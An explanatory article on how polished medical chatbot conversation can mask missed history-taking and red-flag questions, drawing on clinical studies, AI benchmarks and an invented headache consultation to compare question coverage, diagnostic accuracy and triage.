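# Fluency and Clinical Competence in Medical AI: How Polished Conversation Can Hide Gaps in History-Taking and Diagnosis

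## What a consultation must find out, and what fluency is

In a medical consultation, a clinician talks with a patient to find out what may be wrong and decide what to do about it. Conversational AI systems now have the same kind of conversation with millions of people. They write clear, courteous, well-organized prose, much as a good doctor might talk, but they can still fail to ask the question on which the diagnosis, or the urgency of the case, depends.

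### From the opening complaint to the advice

Textbooks divide a consultation into stages. The patient opens with a complaint, such as a cough or a headache. The clinician then takes a history by asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family and circumstances. A physical examination and tests may follow, then a diagnosis, and finally advice or treatment. The advice includes triage, which means deciding how soon the patient needs care and where.

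A full history is long. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Based System for Medical History-Taking* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes practice cases for medical students, each with 59 to 67 points to cover. The points that matter most for the diagnosis carry the most marks. Over 93 practice sessions, 31 students asked 8,606 questions, or about 93 a session.

A working doctor rarely has time for 93 questions. Doctors usually choose which to ask by using the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History*, a teaching paper for student clinicians, contrasts this method with the traditional one, in which the student works through fixed categories in order. In the newer method, the student draws up a short differential from the opening complaint and then asks questions that would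 distinguish between these conditions. Each answer moves a condition up or down the list, and the student uses the new order to choose the next question. The stages of a consultation therefore overlap in practice, and doctors often suggest a diagnosis while still taking the history.

A red flag is a symptom or fact that suggests a dangerous condition and calls for urgent action or further tests. Red flags are worth asking about even when the condition is unlikely, and clinicians mostly expect the answer to be "no". NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, lists 13 features that call for evaluation in a patient with a headache, including a worsening headache with fever, a sudden headache that reaches full intensity within five minutes, and a new neurological deficit, such as weakness in an arm.

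Such lists differ more than an outsider might expect. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* extracted 141 features from ten North American guidelines and narrowed them to seven red flags that the guidelines shared. These include sudden onset, neurological deficit and irritation of the membranes around the brain, which can cause a stiff neck.

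### How much of the diagnosis rests on the history

Medical teachers often say that a careful history gives the diagnosis 80% of the time. *A is for aphorism* (Cooke, 2012) traces the saying to *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). In that study, physicians in a general outpatient clinic wrote down a diagnosis after taking the history and again after examining the patient. In 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis made after the history matched the one on file two months later.

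The number is less reliable than it looks. The physicians had read a referral letter before they asked anything, and in 37 of the 80 patients the family doctor's diagnosis never changed. The clinic's own history-taking changed the diagnosis in 34. The same clinic also made the final diagnosis, so an error that nobody caught within two months counted as a success.

Other researchers have repeated the exercise. Zander (2022), in *A History of Patient History-Taking*, collected six such studies, the earliest from 1947. Their results ranged from 56% to 88%, with a mean of 75.9%. That mean gives a study of 80 patients the same weight as one of 630. Weighting each study by its number of patients lowers the mean to about 66%, because the largest study had the lowest result.

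How often the history alone gives the diagnosis also depends on the setting. Hampton and colleagues studied people whose complaints could wait, and they warned against extending the result to other situations. In emergencies, the history alone gives the diagnosis much less often. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011), in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*, studied patients admitted to a hospital through its emergency department. The history alone gave the diagnosis in about 20% of cases, and history plus examination in roughly another 40%, according to HealthExec's *AIM*. In a study by Leuppi and colleagues, cited in *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients*, the history gave the diagnosis for 41% of 243 patients with chest symptoms.

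The figure of 60 to 80% is a fair summary of the share of outpatients correctly diagnosed from their history, but it is too high for emergency patients. *Developing a clinician-friendly rubric for assessing history-taking skills in medical undergraduates* (Oshimi and Lopez Vera, 2025) uses the same range for a different quantity, the share of the necessary information that a history supplies.

In *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter*, a study of 119 primary care visits, the opening complaint alone gave the doctor the correct hypothesis in 78% of visits, and the history added another 16%. Examination and quick laboratory tests did more to eliminate alternatives than to produce the correct hypothesis. If the opening complaint usually suggests the right diagnosis, much of the later work consists of ruling out others. A chatbot can't examine patients or run laboratory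 tests, so it has to do most of this by asking questions. Clinicians use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before asking enough to exclude the alternatives. It usually does no harm because the first hypothesis is usually right, which makes the habit easy to keep.

### Fluency, empathy and competence

Fluency here means how smooth, well-formed and professional the language is, whatever its clinical content. Empathy means responding to the patient's feelings. Clinical competence is the ability to get the information a case requires, reason from it to likely diagnoses, and advise safely. A doctor can be highly competent without being fluent or empathetic, and can miss meningitis despite being both.

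Medical schools can assess these qualities separately with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates see simulated patients and examiners score them on set criteria. The simulated patient is usually a trained person following a script, but a language model can also play the part. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, the model's replies were accurate about 98 to 99% of the time. Because the script fixes the patient's condition in advance, the examiners know which facts a good history should reveal.

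Oshimi and Lopez Vera report an OSCE of this kind in which the simulated patient had a headache, eventually diagnosed as migraine. 134 final-year medical students in Japan each had 12 minutes to take a history in English. Two assessors watched each student's recording and gave separate marks for language (with fluency as one item), for rapport and other communication skills, and for the medical content of the interview.

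A factor analysis, which groups marks that rise and fall together, put fluency with the other language marks and the completeness of the history in a separate group. Fluency had a loading of 0.92 on the language group and 0.05 on the group with the history items, where a loading near zero means almost no connection. The assessors' overall rating had a loading of 0.50 on language, 0.34 on a group made up mostly of interviewing skills, and only 0.10 on the history items. Marks for building a relationship with the patient didn't distinguish between students because nearly everyone got the same mark.

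This evidence is only suggestive. The students had seen the marking scheme beforehand, and many scored near the top for their histories, which leaves little variation to analyse. The overall rating compared them with students in English-speaking countries, which encourages assessors to weigh their English. The marking scheme also defined fluency only as the flow and tempo of speech. Still, students' fluency marks were almost unrelated to how complete their histories were.

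### Where patients meet a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer requests helpfully.

Most patients who encounter medical AI do so through a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them for triage, to help decide whether to go to a doctor, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations from US volunteers, health is the largest of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten. Health's share peaks around five and six in the morning, when few doctors'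 offices are open.

Clinics may also use an intake system to question patients before they see a clinician. Intake systems do not have to be language models, and a tidy history does not necessarily help the doctor. *Taking a closer look*, a 2026 trial of a history-taking app in out-of-hours practices, found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy. But a clinician can still ask a question the intake system missed, while a person using a chatbot alone has no clinician to ask it.

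### An invented exchange about a headache

In this invented case, a 44-year-old woman writes to a chatbot at eight in the evening. She has had a bad headache since about five, doesn't usually get headaches, and wants to know what to take.

The chatbot says it is sorry she is in pain and that a new headache can be worrying. It asks where the pain is, whether it throbs or presses, how bad it is out of ten, whether light bothers her, and how she has been sleeping. She says the pain is throbbing, all over her head, and an eight out of ten. Light is unpleasant, and she has slept badly in a stressful week. The chatbot thanks her for the clear description. It explains that throbbing pain with sensitivity to light fits a migraine, and that stress and poor sleep are common triggers. It recommends a dark room, plenty of water and ibuprofen at the dose on the packet, and briefly explains each. It adds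 that she should see a doctor if the headache has not settled in a few days, and says it hopes she feels better soon.

The account of migraine is sound and agrees with NICE's diagnostic table. But the chatbot never asks whether the pain peaked within a minute, or about fever, a stiff neck, weakness or blood thinners.

The question about onset matters most. Doctors call a headache that suddenly reaches full strength a thunderclap headache, and Bahra (2020), in *Other primary headaches*, explains that its distinguishing feature is speed, not severity. The international classification requires the pain to peak within one minute, which captures up to 75% of cases; a five-minute limit would capture 95%. Most thunderclap headaches are harmless, but some come from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, and a third of patients with such a bleed have no sign other than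 a headache. Doctors cannot reliably distinguish harmless cases from bleeds by their symptoms, so Bahra concludes that every patient with a thunderclap headache needs investigation. The pain after the initial burst most often resembles migraine, so the woman's throbbing and dislike of light, which seemed to settle the diagnosis, are compatible with either migraine or a thunderclap headache.

Delay also makes a CT scan less likely to detect a bleed. Rawson, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT*, put the scan's sensitivity for such a bleed at 98.7% in the first six hours and at about 86 to 90% after that. The woman has three of those hours left when she writes, but the advice allows her a few days. Rawson and colleagues also set out the Ottawa rule, a checklist for alert adults whose new headache peaked within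 an hour. Any one of six features calls for investigation, including neck pain or stiffness and being 40 or older, so if her pain peaked that quickly, she would qualify on age alone. The rule sends many people without a bleed for tests, and working out how likely a bleed is in a case like hers takes a proper calculation.

Fever with a stiff neck may mean meningitis, and new weakness suggests a problem in the brain itself. Blood thinners make bleeding more likely and make ibuprofen a poor choice. *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department* (Rimmele, Janke and colleagues, 2022) includes them in its checklist for emergency doctors, but the 13 features from NICE and the Ottawa rule do not.

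Someone reading the transcript probably wouldn't notice the missing question. A reader can check a false statement on the page, but spotting an omitted question means comparing the transcript with a list of what the case required, and nothing in the conversation prompts anyone to do that. The chatbot asked five sensible questions, the explanation fits every answer, and the closing line about seeing a doctor looks like a safety check. The explanation fits so well partly because the chatbot asked nothing that could have contradicted it. The woman can't fill the gap either. She doesn't mention how quickly the pain came on because she has no reason to know that this matters more than how strong it is.

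Doctors' records have similar gaps. Rimmele and colleagues reviewed the notes on 1,020 headache patients at a German neurological emergency department. No note covered all nine red flags they checked for, and none recorded whether the headache had a thunderclap onset. Every record included age and fever because the admission routine collected them. The researchers point out that the doctors may well have asked about the rest without writing it down. A complete chat transcript removes this uncertainty because it includes every question the system asked.

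An invented case can only show that such a gap is possible. How common are these gaps in the systems people use? Why do patients, and even the professionals who grade the transcripts, struggle to see them? And how can anyone measure a system's competence without crediting it for how it talks?

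## Which questions the systems ask and which they leave out

A system can miss a question by answering straight away, or by interviewing the patient but leaving some questions out. Researchers who type ordinary health questions into public chatbots mostly see the first problem, while those who instruct a model to take a history see the second.

### Answering before asking

For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to the public web versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama in late 2024. The questions were short and typical of what people type into a search engine, such as how to get rid of a headache. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each reply judged it acceptable or problematic and tagged any problems. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's replies, 27.5% of Gemini's,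 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They rated 5% of Claude's replies unsafe, compared with about 13% of GPT-4o's and of Llama's.

The chatbots' most common fault was failing to take a history, and their rarest was poor writing. The physicians tagged a reply for missing history-taking only when the missing question made the reply problematic. Draelos and colleagues explain that the tag would otherwise have applied to nearly every reply, because the chatbots almost always answered without asking anything.

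Leaving questions out often did no harm. For 80 of the 222 questions, all four chatbots gave acceptable replies. But all four failed when asked what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is. When a parent asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o advised watching the child and calling the pediatrician. It didn't check that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which looks similar and needs emergency removal.

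Llama's replies contained false or outdated content more than three times as often as Claude's, but rates of missing history-taking did not differ significantly among the chatbots. Only one physician judged each reply, though, and no physicians answered the same questions for comparison. The study also ended each conversation after one reply, so it could not count questions a chatbot would have asked later.

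### Questions about danger signs

Few studies count red-flag questions separately. The most direct count from 2026, by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, is small. They wrote four cases in which the patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger over later turns. They ran each case once on each of three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which gave 12 opening replies. In nine of them, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In eight, it asked at least three questions that bore on urgency, sometimes in the same message as the advice.

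One of the patients is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, takes insulin and has skipped a dose, so the cause may be diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. In their first replies, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines, and one asked no questions. All three listed warning signs, but such a list leaves patients to spot the item that applies to them, and a list written with food poisoning in mind gives someone with diabetes little reason to mention insulin.

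Hua and colleagues also typed the same opening message into ChatGPT itself, which did ask about major medical conditions. That question came near the end of a long reply, after advice about sips of water, toast and rice. A patient who felt too ill to read that far would have missed it.

The models' behavior depended on how alarming the opening message sounded. When a patient wrote that their chest hurt, all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions. When a patient wrote that their leg was sore and they might have pulled a muscle, all three gave advice for a strain before asking anything about blood clots. That patient had a swollen calf after a long journey and was taking hormonal contraception, both of which make a clot more likely. In these four cases, the models were most likely to ask about danger signs when the patient had already hinted at danger, which is when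 such questions add the least information.

The researchers then repeated the runs with an instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. The 12 replies no longer gave early home-care advice, and each asked at least three urgency questions. The instruction changed the timing of the questions more than their content, and only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines.

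Hua and colleagues chose their cases to demonstrate the problem, so nine in 12 is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use. Larger test sets include red flags but do not measure that frequency either. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) check that each case's list of "must-ask" items covers the red flags in clinical guidelines, but report a single score for the whole list. In *MedConsultBench*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) label some facts as red flags and check whether a system asks about them before minor details.

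### Twelve models take a history

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play the doctor and conduct the whole interview. Software simulated the patients, answering questions from the hospital records of 437 adults who had been in intensive care. The prompt set the interview in an outpatient clinic and allowed one question per turn for at most 15 turns. The model then had to give a diagnosis, a prescription and a summary of what it had learned.

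GPT-5, which was also one of the 12 models, graded the results on eight dimensions, each worth 5 points, and deducted points for listed faults. The models did best on questioning skill (4.43 to 4.99), professional conduct (4.38 to 4.93) and clear explanation (3.80 to 4.72). They scored lower on summarizing the information (3.19 to 4.21) and prescribing (3.13 to 3.78), and lowest on diagnosis (2.63 to 3.55), handling vague answers (2.57 to 3.32) and information coverage (2.08 to 3.02).

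| Model | Questioning skill | Information coverage | Omitted past medical history | Failed to follow up an uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 2.48 | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.98 | 2.77 | 83% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 4.95 | 2.89 | 87% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.91 | 2.98 | 67% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 4.87 | 2.71 | 66% | 99% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4.85 | 2.85 | 66% | 97% |
| MedGemma | 4.82 | 2.42 | 69% | 98% |
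| Baichuan-M2 | 4.81 | 2.98 | 69% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.81 | 2.08 | 95% | 98% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 4.80 | 3.02 | 63% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | 4.60 | 2.53 | 84% | 90% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 4.43 | 2.74 | 62% | 92% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score. It scored 4.99 for questioning skill, losing an average of 0.01 points per consultation. The grader deducted half a point for most faults in this dimension, so it found about one fault in every 50 consultations. GPT-5.5 lost an average of 2.52 points on information coverage. The grader deducted one point for each critical area left out and half a point for each lesser one, so this is roughly equivalent to missing two critical areas and one lesser one. GPT-5.5 did not ask about past medical history in 93% of cases. The models in Hua and colleagues' study failed to ask the vomiting patient the same kind of question.

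The three models with the highest questioning scores all failed to ask about past medical history in more than 80% of cases. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medicine, had the lowest questioning score because it repeated itself in about half of its consultations, yet it omitted past history least often. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception to this pattern, omitting past history most often despite a middling questioning score.

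In 90% to 99% of consultations, the model also failed to follow up an uncertain answer. When a patient said "not sure" or "don't know", the model had three turns to clarify the answer or rephrase the question. A second question would not always have helped, since the simulated patient's record may have held nothing more, but there was no way to tell without asking.

One of the grader's reports, on a 71-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, shows how marks are deducted. The model asked about swelling, weight gain and his earlier heart failure, but did little to explore a heart attack, a clot in the lung or pneumonia. It never asked about allergies, and at step 15 it asked again about the heart failure, which he had already described. The grader took half a point off questioning skill for the repetition, leaving 4.5. The grader also took half a point off diagnosis, but nothing off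 questioning skill, for the narrow questioning, which was a clear case of premature closure.

The systems also scored higher for questioning skill than for coverage in two other groups of patients. In 119 cases from published case reports, scores ranged from 4.49 to 4.97 for questioning skill and from 2.23 to 2.95 for coverage. In 67 psychological inpatient cases from a Chinese hospital, mostly of adolescents, GPT-5.5 scored 4.95 for questioning skill and 1.44 for coverage.

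### What "questioning skill" rewards

The marking scheme covers less than the name suggests. It deducts points for abrupt changes of topic, repeated questions, questions that mix unrelated topics, leading questions and confrontational ones. It deducts nothing for failing to ask something or for asking something useless. The prompt's limit of one question per turn also makes it hard to mix topics. A score near 5 therefore shows that the questions were clear, civil and not repetitive, which mostly reflects fluency.

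The gap between the two scores, 4.99 and 2.48, also depends on how many points are deducted for each fault. A model can lose at most one point for repeating questions, however many it repeats, but it can lose three for missing critical areas. Different deductions could narrow or widen the gap. How often a model omitted past medical history doesn't depend on the deductions, so it is better evidence than the scores.

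GPT-5 identified the omissions, and the check on its work was fairly weak. Twenty medical experts reviewed 120 consultations, none of them from GPT-5.5, and rated how well GPT-5's assessments matched their own judgment. Median ratings ranged from 4.20 to 4.95 out of 5. The experts could see GPT-5's assessments while rating them, so the ratings show that they found its marks reasonable, but they might have found different omissions on their own. GPT-5 might also favor models from its own family, though it gave GPT-5.5 one of the lower marks for coverage.

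### Whether 15 questions were enough

Fifteen questions is not many compared with the roughly 93 that Liu and colleagues' students asked in each session. Any doctor limited to 15 would have to leave things out, and someone ill enough for intensive care has a lot of symptoms to ask about first.

The limit does not fully explain these omissions. One general question about other illnesses would have brought up the patient's past history. The final summary form in the prompt included a space for medical history, which served as a reminder to ask, although the models could write "Not available" there. Under the same limit, HuatuoGPT-o1 omitted past history in 62% of cases, compared with 93% for GPT-5.5.

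Real online consultations are short too. The 35,792 that Qiao and colleagues drew on averaged 13.1 messages from doctor and patient combined, so 15 questions is generous by comparison.

Gong and colleagues examined how results changed with interview length. They told four models what the marking would cover and let them question simulated patients for up to 12 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, matching about 52% of the must-ask items after nine or ten turns and then levelling off. GPT-5 started below 30% and kept improving throughout the interview, so a limit on turns would hold it back. Qwen3 struggled to pass 30 to 35% however many turns it had. The researchers call this measure "precision", which normally means the share of a model's questions that were on the list, but they interpret it as the share of the list that the model covered. These are different quantities, so the 52% is only a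 rough guide to coverage.

The bigger limitation of *AIPatient Arena* is that no physicians interviewed the same patients. The systems omitted past history in 93% of cases, but without that comparison the study can't show how much worse this is than what a doctor would do with 15 questions, or whether the omission is specific to AI.

### Whether coverage and diagnosis go together

Niu and colleagues calculated how closely the eight scores rose and fell together across all the consultations. Every correlation was below 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that the scores measure separate aspects of a model's behavior.

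The weak correlations are poor evidence that questioning skill and coverage are independent abilities. If almost every GPT-5.5 consultation gets full marks for questioning skill, that score can't vary much with coverage, so the correlation would be weak even if the two abilities were related. Coverage and diagnosis scores both had plenty of room to vary, but the correlation between them was also below 0.13, even though a fuller history should help with diagnosis at least a little. Inconsistent grading could have hidden that connection, and so could a coverage score that counts facts such as allergies, which matter more for safe treatment than for diagnosis.

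The grader also judged whether each conversation contained enough evidence to support a correct diagnosis, and between two thirds and three quarters did, depending on the model. An incomplete history is often enough to reach the diagnosis, which fits the earlier finding that the opening complaint alone usually suggests it. Qiao and colleagues tested 19 models and likewise found that many correct diagnoses came after incomplete or inefficient questioning. A test that scores only the final diagnosis would miss those gaps.

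In 190 cases, all 12 models obtained enough information. Every model's diagnostic score was higher in those cases, by 0.15 to 0.28 points, with GPT-5.5 rising from 3.55 to 3.81. Prescribing scores hardly changed. Niu and colleagues suggest that incomplete questioning explains part of the models' weakness in diagnosis.

It may, but the 190 cases were probably also easier, since an illness is unlikely to be obscure if 12 models all gathered enough information to diagnose it. On the other hand, the researchers compared the 190 with the full set of cases, which includes them, so the difference looks smaller than it would against the remaining cases alone. A cleaner test would keep the case the same and change only how the model gets the facts, as the CRAFT-MD benchmark does by comparing written cases with conversations.

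### Newer models

The models in *AIPatient Arena* are already a generation behind. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer ones in 579 simulated online consultations based on journal case reports and teaching cases. It scored "consultation quality" separately from "clinical decisions". To pass on quality, a model had to address the patient's concerns, avoid needless repetition and contradictory advice, and make no serious errors of medical fact. To pass on decisions, it needed an acceptable diagnosis and an acceptable plan for tests, medicines, procedures, referral and follow-up, where these applied.

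Most models passed the quality assessment in 70 to 90% of consultations, but none passed the decision assessment in more than about 43%. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best combined result, passed on quality in 87% and on decisions in 30%. Its diagnosis was acceptable in 67% of cases, and it lost more marks on medicines and follow-up than on diagnosis. These figures don't count missed questions directly. A system that never asks about past illnesses can still pass on quality, and it fails on decisions only if the omission leads to a bad plan.

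Zhu and colleagues counted how many points each model asked about. The averages ranged from 7.6 per consultation for Grok 4.3 to 26.7 for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. GPT-6 Luna averaged 8.5 points, passed the quality assessment in 84% of consultations and gave an acceptable diagnosis in 39%. Claude Opus 5, at its highest setting, averaged 24.2 points. It passed the quality assessment slightly less often, in 78% of consultations, but gave an acceptable diagnosis in 79%. The two models differ in much more than how many questions they ask, so this comparison can't show that the extra questions led to the better diagnoses.

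Models that asked more questions also tended to write longer replies and make more factual errors. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash had the highest pass rate on decisions, but more than half of its consultations contained at least one misleading or potentially harmful medical statement. Longer replies contain more statements that could be wrong, and Zhu and colleagues caution that the questioning may not cause the errors.

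### Studies with a different pattern

Some studies did not find the combination of good manner and poor coverage seen in *AIPatient Arena*, but they gave the models different tasks and measured manner differently.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations in which members of the public, acting out a medical scenario, used a chatbot to decide what to do. Two experts rated the chatbots with an instrument designed to assess how medical school applicants deal with patients. The chatbots were polite, but they responded inconsistently to emotion and were poor at structuring the conversation, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. GPT-4o got a positive rating for politeness in all four of its conversations and for structuring in none. Some chatbots said they were sorry to hear about the first complaint, then offered no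 comfort when they mentioned an alarming diagnosis.

In *AIPatient Arena*, the models were prompted to conduct an interview, and they asked orderly questions. In the 12 conversations here, users had to keep things on track themselves. This small sample was chosen because the conversations were the longest, and the models were old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The study is better evidence of what a "polite" conversation can leave out than of how often that happens.

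An earlier comparison with doctors found nearly the reverse of the *AIPatient Arena* pattern. Huang, Hsieh and Chang (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT*, ran an OSCE with human simulated patients in Taiwan. Five junior residents interviewed the patients themselves, while five computer science students relayed questions from ChatGPT. On the checklist, which covers asking the right questions among other tasks, the residents and ChatGPT-4 both had a median of 15, and ChatGPT-3.5 had 12. But for the quality of the consultation, including communication and compassion, the simulated patients gave the residents 25 out of 25 and ChatGPT-4 18.

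The lower rating may reflect the students more than the model, since students with no medical training were reading questions off a screen. The tie on the checklist is also uncertain. ChatGPT-4 conducted only 13 of the interviews because the researchers reached its usage limit, and a sample that small could miss a real difference. Its reported interquartile range, 5 to 25, exceeds the checklist's maximum of 24, so the figures contain an error. The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT's medical records tended to leave out negative findings, the "no" answers that help rule conditions out.

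In *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* (2025), an emergency medicine professor graded consultations by ChatGPT and by physicians. ChatGPT averaged 3.91 for history-taking against the physicians' 2.67, and 4.50 for empathy against their 1.75. Its lead in clinical accuracy, 3.75 to 3.33, was not statistically significant. This suggests that doctors don't always take fuller histories than chatbots. But an overall history-taking score doesn't show which questions were left out. Either side could have failed to ask about blood thinners or how quickly a headache began and still received the same score.

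## How missing answers lead to wrong diagnoses and wrong urgency

The chatbot in the headache case never asked how quickly the woman's pain came on. A short calculation shows how much her answer would have mattered.

### The value of one answer

As an illustration, suppose that of 1,000 people with a new, severe headache like hers, 20 (2%) have a bleed over the surface of the brain. Suppose also that 90% of people with a bleed report a sudden onset, as do 10% of those without one.

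| Did the pain come on suddenly? | Bleed | No bleed | Total | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 18 | 98 | 116 | about 16% |
| No | 2 | 882 | 884 | about 0.2% |
| Nobody asked | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

For any question, the odds of the disease after an answer equal the odds before it (here 20 to 980) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often people with the disease give that answer as people without it. Here the ratio is nine for "yes" (90% divided by 10%) and one ninth for "no" (10% divided by 90%).

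Some of the questions the chatbot did ask sound attentive but probably have likelihood ratios close to one, so the answers barely change the estimate. For example, if 50% of people with a bleed and 60% of people without one describe their pain as throbbing, the answer "throbbing" lowers the chance of a bleed from 2% to 1.7%.

Without the answer about onset, 2% is the right estimate of the chance of a bleed and migraine is a reasonable first guess, but all 1,000 people then get the same advice. If the chatbot tells everyone to rest at home, 20 people stay at home with a bleed. If it sends everyone to hospital, 980 people without a bleed make the trip. If it asks about onset and sends only the 116 who say "yes", it catches 18 of the 20 bleeds, and 98 people make an unneeded trip. It still misses two bleeds, which is one reason checklists such as the Ottawa rule have several items.

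The woman can't tell from the reply whether her chance of a bleed is 16% or 0.2%, or whether it is 2% because nobody asked. The paragraph about migraine and a dark room reads equally well in all three cases.

### Two kinds of loss

A model may diagnose a case correctly from a vignette, a written case that gives all the relevant facts at once, and then get the same case wrong in conversation. Accuracy can drop because some facts never came up (elicitation loss) or because the facts were scattered over many replies and the model failed to put them together (integration loss).

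Researchers can separate elicitation loss from integration loss by testing one model on the same cases in three forms. Suppose it diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly from the full vignettes, but only 55 when it interviews simulated patients about the same cases. Someone then summarizes each conversation, including only the facts the patient gave, and the model gets 65 right from the summaries. The fall from 80 to 65 is elicitation loss, because the summaries lack the facts the model didn't elicit. The fall from 65 to 55 is integration loss, because the conversations and summaries contain the same facts.

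A model could get the first 15 cases right only by asking better questions, but it might get the other 10 right simply by summarizing the conversation before answering.

Many vignettes include examination findings and test results that no patient could report. When these are missing from the conversation, the method wrongly counts them as elicitation loss.

### CRAFT-MD

Johri, Jeong and colleagues published this three-way comparison, called CRAFT-MD, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* in January 2025. They used 2,000 vignettes covering 12 specialties, 1,800 of them from questions for the US medical licensing exam. A language model played the patient and answered in everyday language from the vignette. Four other models each played the doctor, then chose a diagnosis from four options.

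| Model | Full vignette | Summary of the conversation | Raw conversation | Elicitation loss | Integration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 15.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 51.3% | 42.6% | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 33.5% | 31.9% | 6.0 | 1.6 |

Each loss is the difference between two neighboring columns, in percentage points. Elicitation loss was the larger of the two for every model, and for GPT-4 it made up more than three quarters of the total loss.

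Listing four options makes diagnosis easier because one of them is correct. Without the options, GPT-4 scored 48.6% on the vignettes, 27.2% on the summaries and 26.4% on the raw conversations. Almost all of this drop was elicitation loss, and the difference between summaries and conversations was no longer statistically significant.

Johri and colleagues also had the models diagnose from the patient's opening description alone. With the four answer options, GPT-4 got 52.0% right. Asking follow-up questions raised its accuracy by about 11 points, while giving it the full vignette raised it by 30. Mistral was slightly more accurate before its interview (44.8%) than after it (42.6%).

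Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations about skin disease. They judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of those it conducted, and that one diagnosis was clearly the most likely by the end of only 53%. The dermatologists also diagnosed the written skin cases, with 86% accuracy on multiple choice, but they didn't interview the simulated patient. CRAFT-MD therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a doctor would lose in the same conversation.

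These four models are now history.

### What newer models lose

Integration loss seems to have shrunk. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 600 exam cases from CRAFT-MD into pieces and gave them to models one turn at a time. The models eventually received every fact without having to ask, so elicitation played no part. When the diagnostic question came only with the last piece, GPT-5-mini scored 95.0%, compared with 95.5% when it saw the whole case at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.2%, compared with 94.1%. These figures may understate the loss in a real conversation, because pieces of a well-written vignette are easier to combine than a patient's rambling answers.

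The same models did worse when they could answer early. In a second version, Fang and colleagues showed the question first and told the model to wait until it had enough information. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right only 76.5% of the time. It corrected most of the errors as more facts arrived and finished at 94.8%, but a patient who logs off after the first answer would miss the correction. Across the 11 models tested, more than half of the answers came within the first two turns.

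Elicitation loss has not shrunk in the same way. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The model playing the doctor starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, then has 50 turns to question the patient or request examinations and tests. The patient answers only what the model asks, and a separate program returns the results that the real doctors obtained. The researchers also gave each model the full case. Finally, they removed the diagnosis from the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, and had the other models diagnose from those transcripts.

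| Model | Full case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

The percentages count partly correct diagnoses as successes. GPT-6 Luna ranked first in diagnosis when given the full case but third when it had to gather the evidence itself, even though it used nearly all of its 50 turns. In general, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were, if anything, slightly longer than the others.

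The last column is the best evidence so far that gathering information matters in its own right, because only the interviewer changes while the case and the diagnosing model stay the same. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu and colleagues) found a modest gain when all the models had obtained enough information. That result supports the same conclusion, but the comparison was less clean.

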